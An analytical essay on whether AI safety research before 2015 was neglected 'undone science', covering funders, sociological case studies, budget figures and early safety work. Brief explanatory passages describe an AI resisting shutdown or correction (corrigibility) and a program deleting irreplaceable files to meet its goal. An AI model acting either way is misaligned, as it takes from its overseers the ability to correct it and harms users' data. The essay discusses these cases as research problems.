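# Undone science and the funding of AI safety research

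## The claim and the institutions it concerns

Undone science is a term from the sociology of science for research that goes unfunded, unfinished or ignored although people outside the funding establishment call it valuable. AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm, looks like a candidate for the label. Before 2015, the large public funders of American computer science and the companies building AI put very little money into it under that name. Many of the people calling for it worked in small institutes outside computer science departments. Private donors then began to fund it on a larger scale, and the field grew.

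A reader of this history may conclude that the way research was funded left AI safety undone, and that donors' money then changed what researchers studied. This strong claim belongs to the political economy of research, the study of how money, institutions and interests determine which questions get investigated. It is plausible in outline but much harder to establish in detail, partly because "AI safety" has two meanings and partly because the funders make decisions in very different ways.

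### Two senses of AI safety

In the narrow sense, AI safety is work explicitly aimed at preventing loss of control over highly capable AI systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the underlying worry at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a report by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, gives a short version. If a factory's AI had the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and was sufficiently capable, it might turn the whole Earth into paperclips, because its goal sets no limit. The harm would come from the system forcefully pursuing a slightly wrong goal, not from misunderstanding its instructions.

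Corrigibility research is an example of work in this narrow sense. An agent that always picks the action scoring highest on a fixed goal has a reason to stop its operators from switching it off or rewriting it, since either would usually lower the score. Corrigibility researchers study how to design an agent that lets its operators correct it anyway.

The broad sense includes all of this, as well as verification (proving that a program meets its specification), robustness, safe learning, transparency and similar work, whatever the researchers' reasons for doing it. For example, testing whether an image classifier still recognises objects in blurred or noisy pictures counts even if the engineer running the test has never thought about losing control of a machine.

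*AI Safety for Everyone*, a literature review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), shows how far apart the two senses are. They searched two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed work, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and ended with 383 papers, which they sorted by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest with "undesirable behavior", which included corrigibility. Their method undercounts the narrow kind of work because it left out online forums such as LessWrong, where much of that discussion takes place. It also undercounts the broad kind, because they kept only papers that gave the need for safe AI as a motive.

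People disagree about which sense of "AI safety" should be used. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, so work on bias or privacy belongs as much as work on catastrophe. They object to reserving the phrase for catastrophic risks from future systems, a habit they trace to its earliest uses. Because their broad definition depends on a project's aim, it would exclude the classifier test if the engineer cared only about accuracy, and it would include a study of discrimination by hiring software. A definition by subject is easier to apply in a history of funding, since grant records show what people meant to study more reliably than why.

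### Four kinds of funder

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which set it up in 1958. It is a mission agency, a public funder that pays for research to serve a set task, in this case defence. The central figure is the programme manager, a specialist hired for a few years, who proposes a programme with a technical goal, wins approval from the agency's leadership, invites proposals and chooses among the teams that apply. One person with an unusual idea can therefore direct a lot of money to it, if it has some plausible use in defence.

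The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds basic research across most of the sciences, largely in universities. *SoK* (2025), a paper on the joint field of computer science and law, recounts that the foundation grew out of a proposal that Vannevar Bush, the US government's wartime head of research, made to President Truman in 1945, and that it opened in 1950. The ideas for research come mainly from the applicants. Researchers submit proposals, a panel of other researchers in the area rates them, and NSF staff make the awards after considering the panel's advice. A proposal that the panel thinks misguided has little chance of being funded. This arrangement protects science from political whim, but it also gives a field's prevailing opinion considerable influence over which research gets funded.

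A company laboratory spends the firm's money. Its researchers may have wide freedom from day to day, but executives decide how large the laboratory is, which teams exist and when a line of work ends. Those executives answer to owners or investors, who expect the research to help the business eventually. For *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, a dissertation in science and technology studies, Work (2016) asked researchers how industry's presence had changed the opportunities and habits of their field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a similar, later shift in safety research, with AI companies and well-funded non-profits increasingly doing work that universities might once have done.

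A private foundation spends a donor's money, and the donor, or staff following the donor's wishes, decides where it goes. A foundation doesn't need customers or votes, so its choice of field can be quite personal. The Kavli Foundation keeps to basic research, and when people ask whether it funds AI, the answer is "not exactly, but yes", Smith writes in *Funding for AI and Other Discoveries*. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that began as a project within GiveWell and now calls itself Coefficient Giving, instead compares causes by what is at stake and how few others fund them. It could take up a subject on the judgement of very few people. GiveWell names two main advisers on AI risk in 2015, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt. At the time, Amodei worked in a laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu and Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford, according to Coefficient Giving's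 *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Some donors give their money to an intermediary that chooses the projects for them. The intermediary issues a request for proposals, a public call naming the topics on which it will consider applications.

### The argument in five premises

The full claim has five premises. Any one could be false while the others are true, so each is listed with the kind of evidence that would count against it.

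1. There was very little AI safety research before 2015. Budgets, grant records or papers showing a substantial body of such work would count against this.
2. More could have been done. This fails if the research had to wait for methods or AI systems that did not yet exist.
3. People outside the main funders had said it was worth doing. If the calls came only from the funders' own circle, or only after the money arrived, the premise is wrong.
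4. The way research was funded, and not something else, kept it undone. Evidence that researchers with money to spend as they liked also stayed away would tell against this.
5. Donors' money then changed which questions were studied. The premise loses its force if people without donor money took up the same questions at the same time, or if grantees carried on with their old work under a new name.

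The dividing year is 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit in Boston, published an open letter on AI research priorities that leading researchers signed. Elon Musk also gave the institute $10 million that year to distribute in grants. Mainstream computer scientists, who GiveWell judged had given these risks limited attention before the letter, could then apply for money to study them.

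Together, premises 1 to 4 mean that AI safety was undone science. Premise 5 adds a claim about the remedy that does not follow from the other four. Even if a funding system had neglected a subject for years, donors might then have funded research that would have happened anyway.

The argument must also use "AI safety" in the same sense throughout. In the narrow sense, the shortage of research before 2015 is easy to believe, since GiveWell could list only a few small institutes, two of which had about $1 million a year each. But it is much less obvious that more could have been done, because the highly capable systems in question did not exist. GiveWell also worried that early work might prove redundant once the risks came closer and other people took them up. In the broad sense, useful work was clearly possible, because engineers were already doing some of it, but the shortage becomes doubtful.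 Showing that research was scarce in the narrow sense and feasible in the broad sense does not show that any one body of research was both missing and possible.

It is similarly hard to say who counts as an outsider. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and whose writings Transformer treats as the origin of the modern field, plainly does. So does Bostrom, at least to a computer science department. Yet in 2008–09 the main American society for AI research, the AAAI, convened its own panel on the long-term future of the subject, chaired by a Microsoft research director and a Cornell professor. In the passage that GiveWell quotes, the panellists were mostly sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI might rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability, but agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems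 would be valuable. Insiders had therefore already endorsed part of the broad agenda while doubting the premise of the narrow one. The signatories of the 2015 letter included the head of Facebook's AI laboratory and the founders of the AI company DeepMind, but GiveWell could not tell how many signatories meant to support research on loss of control in particular.

The argument depends most on its causal premise, number 4, which also has the strongest rival explanations. One is embarrassment. The public first encountered the idea of AI as a threat to humanity in science fiction, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that similarly sensational press coverage deterred some academics. Another is disbelief, which the AAAI panel expressed. Neither seems to be about funding. But if most researchers in a field think a question silly, and a panel of those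 researchers rates the proposals, their disbelief and the funding system act as a single cause. The two are easier to separate at DARPA, where a programme manager can back an idea that most of the field rejects. The lack of a large programme there would therefore need a different explanation from the lack of one at the NSF.

Early evidence about the effect of the donors' money is ambiguous. The Future of Life Institute's first round drew more than 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total, according to GiveWell. That could mean that many researchers had been waiting for a chance to do this work, but it could equally mean that researchers apply for money when it is offered. Five years later, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* still reported no known technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. This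 is weaker evidence against the donors' influence than it may seem, because a project can aim to keep AI under control without mentioning extinction.

### From chemicals to computer science

*Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) developed the concept far from AI, mainly through three cases in health and the environment. These were the fight over whether to phase out chlorinated industrial chemicals as a class, air sampling by people living beside refineries with cheap devices known as buckets, and the neglected search for environmental causes of breast cancer. A fourth study drew on interviews with 41 researchers about topics that scientists in several disciplines avoid. The paper explicitly leaves open whether the idea holds for scientific fields in general.

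Applying the concept of undone science to AI safety is an extension that needs an argument, because the cases differ in significant ways. In the chlorine and refinery disputes, the missing research threatened an identifiable industry, and the people asking for it feared for their own health or their neighbours'. Before 2015, nobody had been harmed by losing control of a highly capable AI, and the outsiders calling for safety research soon had the support of one of the world's richest men. Frickel and colleagues leave some room for this, since they count divisions among elites as one of the opportunities for neglected research to get done. But a billionaire who funds the challengers could provide such an opportunity or simply be another member of an elite deciding what scientists work on, and the concept alone is not enough to tell which.

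Nobody appears to have published an application of undone science to AI safety's funding history. The nearest work, *What is 'undone computer science'?* (Enguehard, Munch-Maccagnoni and Naibo, 2026), introduces a special journal issue that applies the concept to computer science as a whole. It credits an earlier case study, Dawn Nafus's 2018 article on letting people explore data about their own lives by hand before anyone automates the analysis. The issue includes a paper on "shallow" machine learning as an alternative to the costly deep learning methods that large technology companies promote. Enguehard and colleagues also broaden the concept to include gaps that computer scientists notice themselves, and causes such as the blind spots of a dominant paradigm. AI safety would fit this broader definition more easily, because outsiders would not need to have named the gap and money would not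 need to have caused it, but the argument would then reveal much less about funders.

The same group organises a conference, Undone Computer Science. Its 2024 *Programme* ranged from internet censorship to the ways computer science hinders climate research, with no talk on AI safety under that name. The 2026 *Conference programme* had a session on AI but no talk on loss of control. Outside that session, Ismail Harrando and Alexander Kindel spoke on "the undone science of model validation", which falls within AI safety in the broad sense. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* covers the philanthropy that grew up around extreme risks from AI.

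## What undone science means

The phrase "undone science" comes from an argument about what scholars in science and technology studies, the social study of how research and technology get made, should work on. Most of these scholars studied discoveries and controversies that had already happened. Woodhouse, Hess and colleagues (2002) argued in *Science Studies and Activism* that they should also study projects nobody had begun and methods that scientists had dismissed out of hand. They used the new phrase for socially relevant areas that few people study, often because no group has both the money and the interest.

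One of Woodhouse and colleagues' examples was defence without weapons. A country that planned to resist an invader through strikes and mass non-cooperation would need communication networks that the invader could not easily shut down, and farms and power supplies that kept working under pressure. Armed forces have large research budgets but little reason to study such systems, and peace groups could hardly afford to. In this early version of the idea, research can go undone without anyone opposing it. Woodhouse and colleagues also suggested other causes, including the exclusion of affected people from science policy and the momentum of earlier choices.

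### From a missing patron to a structured absence

David Hess, who co-wrote the 2002 paper, made the idea more political in his book *Alternative Pathways in Science and Industry* (2007). According to a review by Brian Martin, who also co-wrote the paper, Hess argues that groups with money and power have the greatest influence over which research gets done. Environmentalists therefore can't back their proposals with as much authoritative research as their opponents can.

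Frickel, Hess and colleagues described in 2010 how research comes to be left undone. Research has become expensive, so it depends on funders, and elites set the agendas of both public and private funders. The questions that get funded tend to fit those elites' interests and assumptions, so a group that challenges an industry finds that the studies it needs don't exist. Frickel and colleagues call this only a tendency, because scientists keep some independence and can do some research without a grant. Even when the research is done, scientists who produce unwelcome results can lose standing.

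Their definition requires that movements or other civil society organisations have identified the neglected research as having "potentially broad social benefit". The paper's abstract is slightly looser, saying that such groups "often" identify the research, which would allow for undone science that no group has yet noticed.

Hess's *Undone Science* (2016) defines the term as "the systematically produced absence of knowledge" that certain movements and "other mobilized publics" consider potentially valuable for their goals. These movements try to change an industry, whether by ending a process, developing an alternative technology, reorganising companies or giving more people access to a product. Each aim has its own kind of missing research. For example, opponents of a technology want studies of its hazards, while campaigners for access may want research on neglected diseases.

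The 2016 wording puts a cause into the definition. The 2010 paper discussed the "systematic nonproduction" of knowledge, but its definition also covered topics that had simply been overlooked. The phrase "systematically produced" excludes those. Hess attributes the absence to relations of inequality that show up in funders' priorities, in a passage from the book quoted in Raza's *Science as Social Struggle*. Anyone who calls a field undone science in this sense is therefore already claiming that the funding system caused the gap, and can't use the label as evidence for that claim. Raza, who reviews the book from the left, objects that Hess leaves capitalism in the background instead of explaining how it affects science. A reader with different politics could make a similar complaint, because "inequality" is a vague explanation until someone traces it to a particular budget.

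The two definitions also differ on who benefits, with the 2010 one referring to society broadly and the 2016 one to the movement's own goals. A movement can want knowledge that would help nobody else. Hess later restored part of the older condition in *Undone Science and Smart Cities* (2022), which describes undone science as arising when people campaigning for the public good look for studies to support their concerns and find few or none. Because a "low volume" of research counts as a gap, a handful of papers is not enough to refute a historical claim that research on a topic was undone.

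*Undone science and social movements* (2015), a handbook chapter by Hess, sorts undone science by type of movement. It classes undone science as a known unknown, a gap that somebody can already describe. Hess's 2022 revision stresses that the concept applies to whole research fields and organised publics, whereas much earlier work had concentrated on the individual layperson. One scientist's rejected grant application is therefore not an instance of undone science, although a long run of similar rejections might be evidence of one.

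### The 2010 case studies

Frickel and colleagues brought together four projects they had designed independently. All four relied mainly on interviews or on observation from inside an organisation. These methods are good for learning how people argue over a gap in knowledge, but weaker for establishing that a funder's priorities caused the gap. None of the projects was based on grant records or rejected proposals.

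Jeff Howard studied the chlorine dispute through 27 interviews, averaging an hour, with regulators, environmental campaigners, industrial chemists and others. Some interviewees worked for the International Joint Commission, a US–Canadian body that had backed a phase-out because of pollution around the Great Lakes. He also read reports, press coverage, research articles and congressional testimony.

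American and Canadian regulators followed what Howard calls the risk approach, in which a chemical stays in use until somebody proves that it, individually, is harmful. The commission and Greenpeace wanted a precautionary approach that treated all chlorinated chemicals as suspect and made companies justify any exceptions. Howard found that each approach favoured some research and left corresponding research undone.

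| Approach | Research done, or that would be done | Research left undone |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Government identifies unsafe chlorine chemicals case by case | A systematic search for all the unsafe ones |
| Risk | Industry systematically develops chlorine chemicals | Systematic development of alternatives without chlorine |
| Precaution | Industry systematically develops alternatives | Industry identifies the few chlorine chemicals that are both essential and safe |

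The systematic search for unsafe chemicals was what Howard calls undoable science. There were perhaps tens of thousands of chlorinated products, by-products and breakdown products, and no agency had the money or the technical means to test them all. Demanding more tests could hurt the campaigners' cause, because it supported a system that would act only after the tests were complete. Developing alternatives to chlorine was technically feasible, but it lacked money and few chemists were devoted to it, after companies had concentrated on chlorine for a century.

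Gwen Ottinger worked as a technical volunteer for two groups, one in California and one in Louisiana, that supported the refinery neighbours' air sampling. She spent ten hours a week with each group between 2001 and 2003, and interviewed 13 people in California and more than 40 in Louisiana. The residents' "buckets" collected air for a few minutes, often during an accident or when a plant was burning off gas. Regulators usually sampled for 24 hours every sixth day. The residents and the regulators used the same laboratory analysis, which gave the residents' results some credibility. After residents of Norco, Louisiana, found very high concentrations of toxic chemicals, Shell began an extensive monitoring programme there.

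The official standards also gave experts a reason to dismiss the buckets. Louisiana set its limits as averages over eight hours or a year, so a state official could reject any comparison between a limit and a sample taken over a few minutes. Shell's programme also measured long-term averages, so it produced a lot of new data without answering the residents' question about how short bursts of pollution affected their health. More money for a subject can therefore leave the original question unanswered if the accepted methods exclude it.

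Sahra Gibbon's study of breast cancer advocacy shows that a movement may disagree about which research is undone. She did fieldwork at a prominent British research charity in 1999–2001 and again in 2005–2006, with more than 45 interviews and five focus groups. A minority of campaigners elsewhere wanted research on environmental causes of the disease. The women Gibbon met were outsiders to science who mostly raised money for genetic research, and so helped to pay for the dominant agenda. Few of them wanted any influence over what the scientists studied, and some thought that giving lay people a say might lower scientific standards.

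Joanna Kempner and her colleagues studied research that people want to prevent. They held 10 pilot interviews and 41 longer ones with researchers at prestigious American universities, in fields from microbiology to the study of alcohol and drugs. They chose the fields to show the range of "forbidden knowledge", so the results don't indicate how common it is. Researchers said that unwritten rules constrained them more often than formal bans did, and that they learned these rules by seeing a colleague's work attacked. One avoided experiments on primates for fear of animal rights activists. Alcohol researchers wanted to test whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation, but many avoided such studies because Alcoholics Anonymous had persuaded much of the public that alcoholics must abstain for life.

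Kempner's interviews complicate the political account of undone science by showing that movements can stop research as well as demand it, and that researchers can leave a topic while the money available for it stays much the same. A low number of grants might then reflect a low number of applicants, since researchers may have had their own reasons not to apply.

### Kinds of not knowing

Matthias Gross's *The unknown in process* (2007) tried to clarify words such as "ignorance" and "non-knowledge", which sociologists had been using in conflicting senses. Frickel and colleagues adopted three of his terms. Non-knowledge is a known gap that people think worth filling. Negative knowledge is a known gap that people think is dangerous to fill or not worth filling. Nescience is a gap that nobody is aware of until a surprise reveals it.

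The damage to the ozone layer fits the description of nescience. Chemists first made chlorofluorocarbons, the gases responsible, at the end of the 1920s, and companies assessed some of the risks before mass production began in the 1930s. Wehling's *Why Science Does Not Know*, a history of the idea of scientific ignorance, recounts that nobody considered whether the gases might rise into the stratosphere and break up there. Undone science excludes cases like this because somebody has to identify a gap before a movement can ask for research on it or a funder can refuse.

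Whether missing knowledge counts as non-knowledge or negative knowledge depends on who is judging whether it is worth having. In the chlorine dispute, both sides agreed that many chlorinated chemicals had few alternatives. Greenpeace saw the missing alternatives as non-knowledge, substances and processes that chemists ought to develop. The chlorine industry had the money to develop them, but saw them as closer to negative knowledge because it thought chlorine was inevitable and could see only an ideological motive for replacing it.

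A gap can also move from one category to the other, and Gross emphasises such changes. Environmental causes of breast cancer were negative knowledge to most British cancer researchers, but geneticists' growing interest in how genes and environment interact could make the question respectable. If that happened, the movement's demand and the scientists' curiosity would both be plausible causes of the new research.

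"Negative knowledge" can mean knowledge considered worthless or knowledge considered dangerous. A funder who thinks a study is worthless will refuse to pay for it but has no reason to mind if somebody else does, while one who thinks it is dangerous may try to stop it altogether. Wanting not to know is sometimes sensible. Gross's *Don't mind the knowledge gap* gives the example of a patient's right not to receive medical information. Treating a topic as negative knowledge therefore doesn't by itself show that a funder is biased or mistaken.

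### Doubt, secrecy and empty budgets

Agnotology, the study of how ignorance comes about, is the best-known field related to undone science. The historian Robert Proctor, who introduced the term, originally meant it to cover many causes of ignorance, including failures to fund research. Wehling points out that agnotologists have instead concentrated on companies that deliberately create doubt. From the 1950s to the 1990s, for example, the tobacco industry worked to make the link between smoking and lung cancer look unproven. The industry was attacking existing research, whereas in a case of undone science there would have been few studies to attack.

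Secret research also differs from undone science, because somebody has the knowledge and keeps it from others. In a search of published papers, a classified military project or a company's unpublished results can look the same as research that nobody has done. A lack of papers is therefore weak evidence that research is undone when the likely researchers had reasons not to publish.

Robert Merton, a founder of the sociology of science, used the term "specified ignorance" for what researchers know they don't yet know but need to know to make progress. It is an ordinary and useful part of research, and Gaudet (2014), in *Absence and Presence in Science*, argues that natural scientists treat ignorance as valuable because it drives their work. The open problems listed at the end of a paper are specified ignorance. Such a problem becomes a candidate for undone science only if people outside the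 field's leadership want an answer and the way research is organised keeps them from getting one. Scientists' own theories affect which problems they list, since a theory can lead them to decide that a gap they see isn't worth studying.

Undone science involves a pattern in which proposals are refused, and that pattern comes from how the system works. This distinguishes it from a plain lack of money, which leads every funder to turn down some good proposals. The pattern can be hard to find by asking scientists. Wehling describes an ethnographic study by June Jeon, who found that researchers readily drop a topic when its funding ends and explain the move as a sign of maturity, since a mature scientist should be open to new problems. Their explanation may be sincere, but it leaves out the money. Looking only at budgets can also mislead, because the researchers Kempner interviewed avoided topics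 for reasons that a budget would not show.

### Four tests

These definitions and cases yield four tests for whether a gap in research was undone science.

1. *Outsiders named the gap.* People with little control over the relevant budgets must have asked for the research before the money came. This follows from the role that the definitions from 2010 onwards give to movements and other organised publics. It is enough that some outsiders asked, since Gibbon's case shows that they rarely all agree.
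2. *The work was feasible.* Researchers must have been able to make useful progress with the methods and objects of the time. Howard's systematic search for unsafe chemicals fails here.
3. *The absence was systematic.* The gap must have lasted for years or recurred across several funders, and there must be evidence of a rule, interest or habit of judgement that explains it. This is the condition that Hess added to the definition in 2016.
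4. *The expected benefit was broad.* The research must have promised something to people beyond those asking for it, as the 2010 definition requires. What counts is the benefit that people could reasonably expect at the time, so research that later disappointed can still pass.

The second test is stricter than the definitions in the literature. Howard treats undoable science as a category of undone science, and Hess accepts that research can count as undone even if it isn't doable, at least in time to affect a political decision. This broader definition makes sense for scholars who study how movements argue, but it is less suitable for asking whether funders were responsible for a gap. If nobody could have done the work, the funders' refusal to pay for it made no difference.

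Rare diseases are a fairly clear case of undone science. Mainstream medical and pharmaceutical research long neglected them, until patients' associations drew doctors' and politicians' attention to them, according to *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, a paper on civil society and technology. The patients were outsiders to drug research. The neglect was systematic because a company can expect little profit from a drug that few people will buy. Feasibility differs between diseases, but at least part of the work had been possible, since companies developed many new treatments after the US Congress offered tax credits and seven years of market exclusivity in the Orphan Drug Act of 1983.

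The breadth of the benefit depends on how one defines the research gap. Each rare disease affects few people, but rare diseases as a class affect many millions, so the case for calling the missing research undone science is much stronger for the whole class than for any one disease. The same choice comes up in other fields, and a campaigner will naturally pick the definition that makes the benefit look largest.

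It is harder to apply the tests to the dispute over wireless smart meters, which measure a household's electricity use and send the readings to the supplier by radio. *Smart Meters and Public Acceptance* (Hess, 2014) found that opposition often centred on health, though people also worried about privacy, security and cost. Hess's 2022 study compared three kinds of American opponent: local networks against the meters, privacy organisations, and groups that want less exposure to electromagnetic fields. Their uses of science included publicising risks and gathering data themselves, suggesting uncontroversial topics for future research, and complaining of deeper gaps in the research. It makes little sense to apply the tests to the opposition as a whole, because its members were asking for such different things.

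The demand for privacy research doesn't look like undone science, because researchers and regulators were already working on privacy. *Wireless smart meters and public acceptance*, a paper on California that Hess wrote with Jonathan Coley, notes that regulatory policy and research on the meters' social implications had both focused on privacy, security and accuracy. Health received less attention, although it was important in the public debate.

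The demand for health research clearly passes the first test, since it came from homeowners and independent experts who disagreed with the official position. It partly passes the second. Engineers can easily measure what a meter emits, but a study that could rule out any harm from decades of weak exposure may be as impossible to carry out as Howard's search.

The third test is the hardest to apply. Regulators recognise health effects from this kind of radiation only when they come from heating. That rule gives officials little reason to pay for studies of other effects, much as Louisiana's averages gave officials there little reason to study short bursts of pollution. But the rule also reflects a scientific judgement. Radio waves carry too little energy to break chemical bonds, and there are already many studies of mobile phones, which expose people to similar waves. If regulators weighed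 that evidence fairly, they had a good reason to leave the research undone.

The fourth test also depends on how plausible the harm was on the evidence of the time. Meters are in so many homes that research revealing a real danger would benefit a very large number of people. If the danger was never plausible, the expected benefit was small. The tests can't settle how plausible it was, but they do show that the dispute depends on it. Sceptical computer scientists raised much the same issue about AI safety in the narrow sense.

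### Can any unfunded wish count?

The main criticism of undone science is that the label is too easy to apply. Anyone whose preferred project lacks funding can call it undone and blame the powerful. Woodhouse and colleagues admitted from the start that nobody has a formula for the right balance of research, so nobody can prove that the existing balance is wrong. They answered that scholars also use personal judgement to choose ordinary research topics, and that some imbalances are stark, such as the gap between what rich countries research and what poor countries need.

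This is a reasonable defence of choosing to study neglected topics, but it doesn't distinguish undone science from research that someone merely wishes existed. Howard's pairs suggest a better reply. Anyone with a wish can point to missing research, but someone claiming undone science should also be able to identify the research that funders supported instead and the rule or interest that favoured it. Other people can check those claims. Bell (2021), in *Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine*, notes that where research on a product's dangers is missing, there is often much more industry-funded research supporting its safety. A historian can count the studies on each side.

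The reply works because some research fails to qualify as undone science. Privacy research on smart meters doesn't qualify because it already existed, nor does testing every chlorinated chemical, which was impossible. Judging whether a benefit is broad still involves values, and deciding who counts as an outsider can be awkward. Bell warns against assuming that a dispute has clear sides. In France, feminists generally supported the introduction of epidural pain relief in childbirth, but some have more recently condemned its routine use.

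A harder version of the criticism concerns history. In *Ecology's inattention to the city* (2024), Chalmandrier, Boisvert and colleagues examined the common story that ecologists ignored cities until urban ecology emerged. A botanist complained of this neglect at a scientific meeting in Chicago in 1970, and urban ecologists later repeated the complaint when arguing for their field. Chalmandrier and colleagues analysed publications and Swiss nature inventories, interviewed ecologists and watched them work. They found that ecological research in cities took place before urban ecology emerged and continued alongside it.

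The neglect was partly real, since ecology had taken forests, lakes and islands as its models and had rarely tried to explain the city itself. But the people who described this neglect had an interest in making their field look new, and they searched past work for the subject as they now defined it. Chalmandrier and colleagues argue that a topic can only be called absent from a particular body of work, and that the claim stands until somebody finds the topic elsewhere. When they invited local biologists to a workshop because their research seemed to fit, the biologists introduced themselves by their own specialities and did not mention urban ecology, so anyone searching for that label would have missed them.

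## How much AI safety research existed before 2015

A search for "AI safety" in work published before 2015 will miss relevant research, because many people working on the subject called it something else. The organisations that openly set out to prevent loss of control over highly capable AI had very little money between them. But research on making machines behave safely goes back decades, and the NSF and the US Navy paid for some of it.

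### Two institutes and $1.75 million

In AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar estimated how much organisations spent each year on AI safety in the narrow sense. He found that in 2014 almost all the work took place at two institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. Together they spent $1.75m, of which MIRI spent about $0.95m.

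Even this small sum covered more than technical research. FHI worked mainly on "macrostrategy", the study of which large choices matter most for humanity's long-term future. MIRI did technical work, but it favoured mathematics and formal logic and paid little attention to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that was then transforming AI. So, as far as Farquhar could find, the world spent roughly $1m on technical research into loss of control in 2014, and hardly any of that research dealt with the kind of AI that companies were starting to build. For scale, MIRI spent $1.75m in 2016 and ended that year with seven research fellows.

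GiveWell separately reported revenue of $1,237,557 for MIRI in 2014 and a budget of about $1m for FHI in 2013, which add up to about $2.2m. This is somewhat higher than Farquhar's total, but revenue is different from spending, and FHI also studied threats to humanity unrelated to AI. GiveWell also named three other groups interested in the subject, at Cambridge, at Stanford and in Boston, which were all too new to have budget figures.

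The estimate depends heavily on which work Farquhar counted. He included self-described AI safety projects and others that people in the field described that way. For organisations with wider interests, he estimated the share of their work that qualified. He left out policy work on near-term AI, as well as research on verification, control, auditing and transparency that people did for reasons other than AI safety. He explained that such research goes on in mainstream computer science, where it is much harder to judge relevance and get budget data.

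This method is reasonable for his purpose of describing a community, but it produces zeros that are easy to misread. Several university projects that later received donors' money appear in his figures with no spending in 2014. One of them, at Carnegie Mellon University, was about verifying AI-based "cyber-physical systems", meaning physical machinery under software control. The NSF was already funding a programme on such systems by then. The zero means that Carnegie Mellon had no project under the heading of AI safety, and doesn't measure how much the university's researchers already knew about the problem.

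Money is also an uneven measure of effort. Farquhar pointed out that a researcher who moved from a lightly funded non-profit to a company could cost about ten times as much without doing ten times the work. Researchers at small institutes cost little, so $1.75m in 2014 probably paid for more work than it would have at a company laboratory a few years later.

### One budget line for comparison

The NSF's Division of Information and Intelligent Systems, which funds much of the foundation's AI research, spent $184.87m in the 2014 fiscal year, according to *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*, a chapter of the foundation's 2016 budget request. MIRI and FHI together spent $1.75m, about 0.95% of that.

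The comparison gives little more than a sense of scale. The $1.75m came from outside the NSF, so the percentage does not measure the share of its own money that the NSF spent on safety. One of the institutes was British, while the budget line is American. The line also covers subjects other than AI, such as how people use computers and how to manage large collections of data, and it includes $11.15m for education. It excludes spending by DARPA, companies and every other country.

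Other budget lines would give quite different percentages. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* quotes a rough calculation by Muehlhauser and Sinick, who assumed that the division split its money equally among its three programmes. On that assumption, Robust Intelligence, which despite its name was the NSF's general programme for AI, received about $56m in 2011. The same assumption gives about $62m for 2014. The institutes' spending was 2.8% of that amount, and 0.2% of the $892.60m spent by the NSF's whole computing directorate.

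The definition of safety matters much more than the choice of budget line. If 2% of the division's money in 2014 had gone to safety in the broad sense, for example, that one NSF division would have spent $3.7m on it, twice the narrow total. Any share above 0.95% would mean that the NSF outspent both institutes. The division spent about $1.02bn between 2009 and 2014, so each 1% that went to safety over that period would amount to about $10m.

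Other parts of the NSF probably also funded some relevant work. The computing directorate put $71.18m into its programme on secure and trustworthy computing in 2014, and its plans for 2016 included new methods for verifying software and hardware. Most of this was presumably ordinary computer security and engineering that had little to do with AI. Counting all of it would make the broad total enormous and the term "AI safety" nearly useless. A budget table can't show which work should count, so it is better to look at what researchers did.

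### Deleted files and electric elves

In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, asked how to stop software from doing harm while it follows orders. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of the paper's examples, a very small-scale version of Bostrom's paperclip factory, a program told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up.

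Weld and Etzioni worked on planners, programs that search for a series of actions leading from a known starting point to a goal. They added two kinds of instruction:

- *Dont-disturb* protects a condition throughout the plan. If the condition is true at the start, it must still be true after every action.
- *Restore* lets the condition lapse for a while. It must be true again at the end, unless the goal itself rules that out.

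A dont-disturb instruction overrides the goal, and the goal overrides a restore instruction. The agent would therefore refuse an order that it could carry out only by deleting valuable files, but it would leave a file uncompressed if the order required it. Dont-disturb instructions forbid only new damage, so an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them, and a user can add any number of them without creating a contradiction.

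Before adding an action to its plan, the planner compares each of its effects with each dont-disturb instruction. If it finds a conflict, it can check whether the effect was already present at the start, prevent the effect, make the effect harmless or drop the action. In the disk example, the planner can copy the file to tape before deleting it, or look for another way to free up space. The check is fast, but the extra restrictions can make the search for a plan much longer.

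The method works only if the agent knows everything relevant about its world, nothing else changes that world, and every action has a predictable result. Weld and Etzioni mainly wanted to persuade colleagues that society would reject autonomous agents unless somebody found a credible way to make them safe, and they did not present their scheme as the right one. The paper would count as AI safety even for Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who require a project to aim at reducing harm. It falls outside the narrow sense only because its agents were not highly capable.

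Seven years later, Pynadath and Tambe answered the call to arms in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2001). Around that time they also helped to build the Electric Elves, software assistants for a group of researchers at the University of Southern California. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* explains how each assistant decided whether to act on its own or hand a decision to a person. An assistant might have to transfer control several times if, for example, the person did not reply. The assistants ran day and night for months and made many thousands of these decisions. Some users wanted a guarantee that control would always pass to them in particular circumstances, a modest, practical form of the demand for human control over AI.

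### Learning without breaking things

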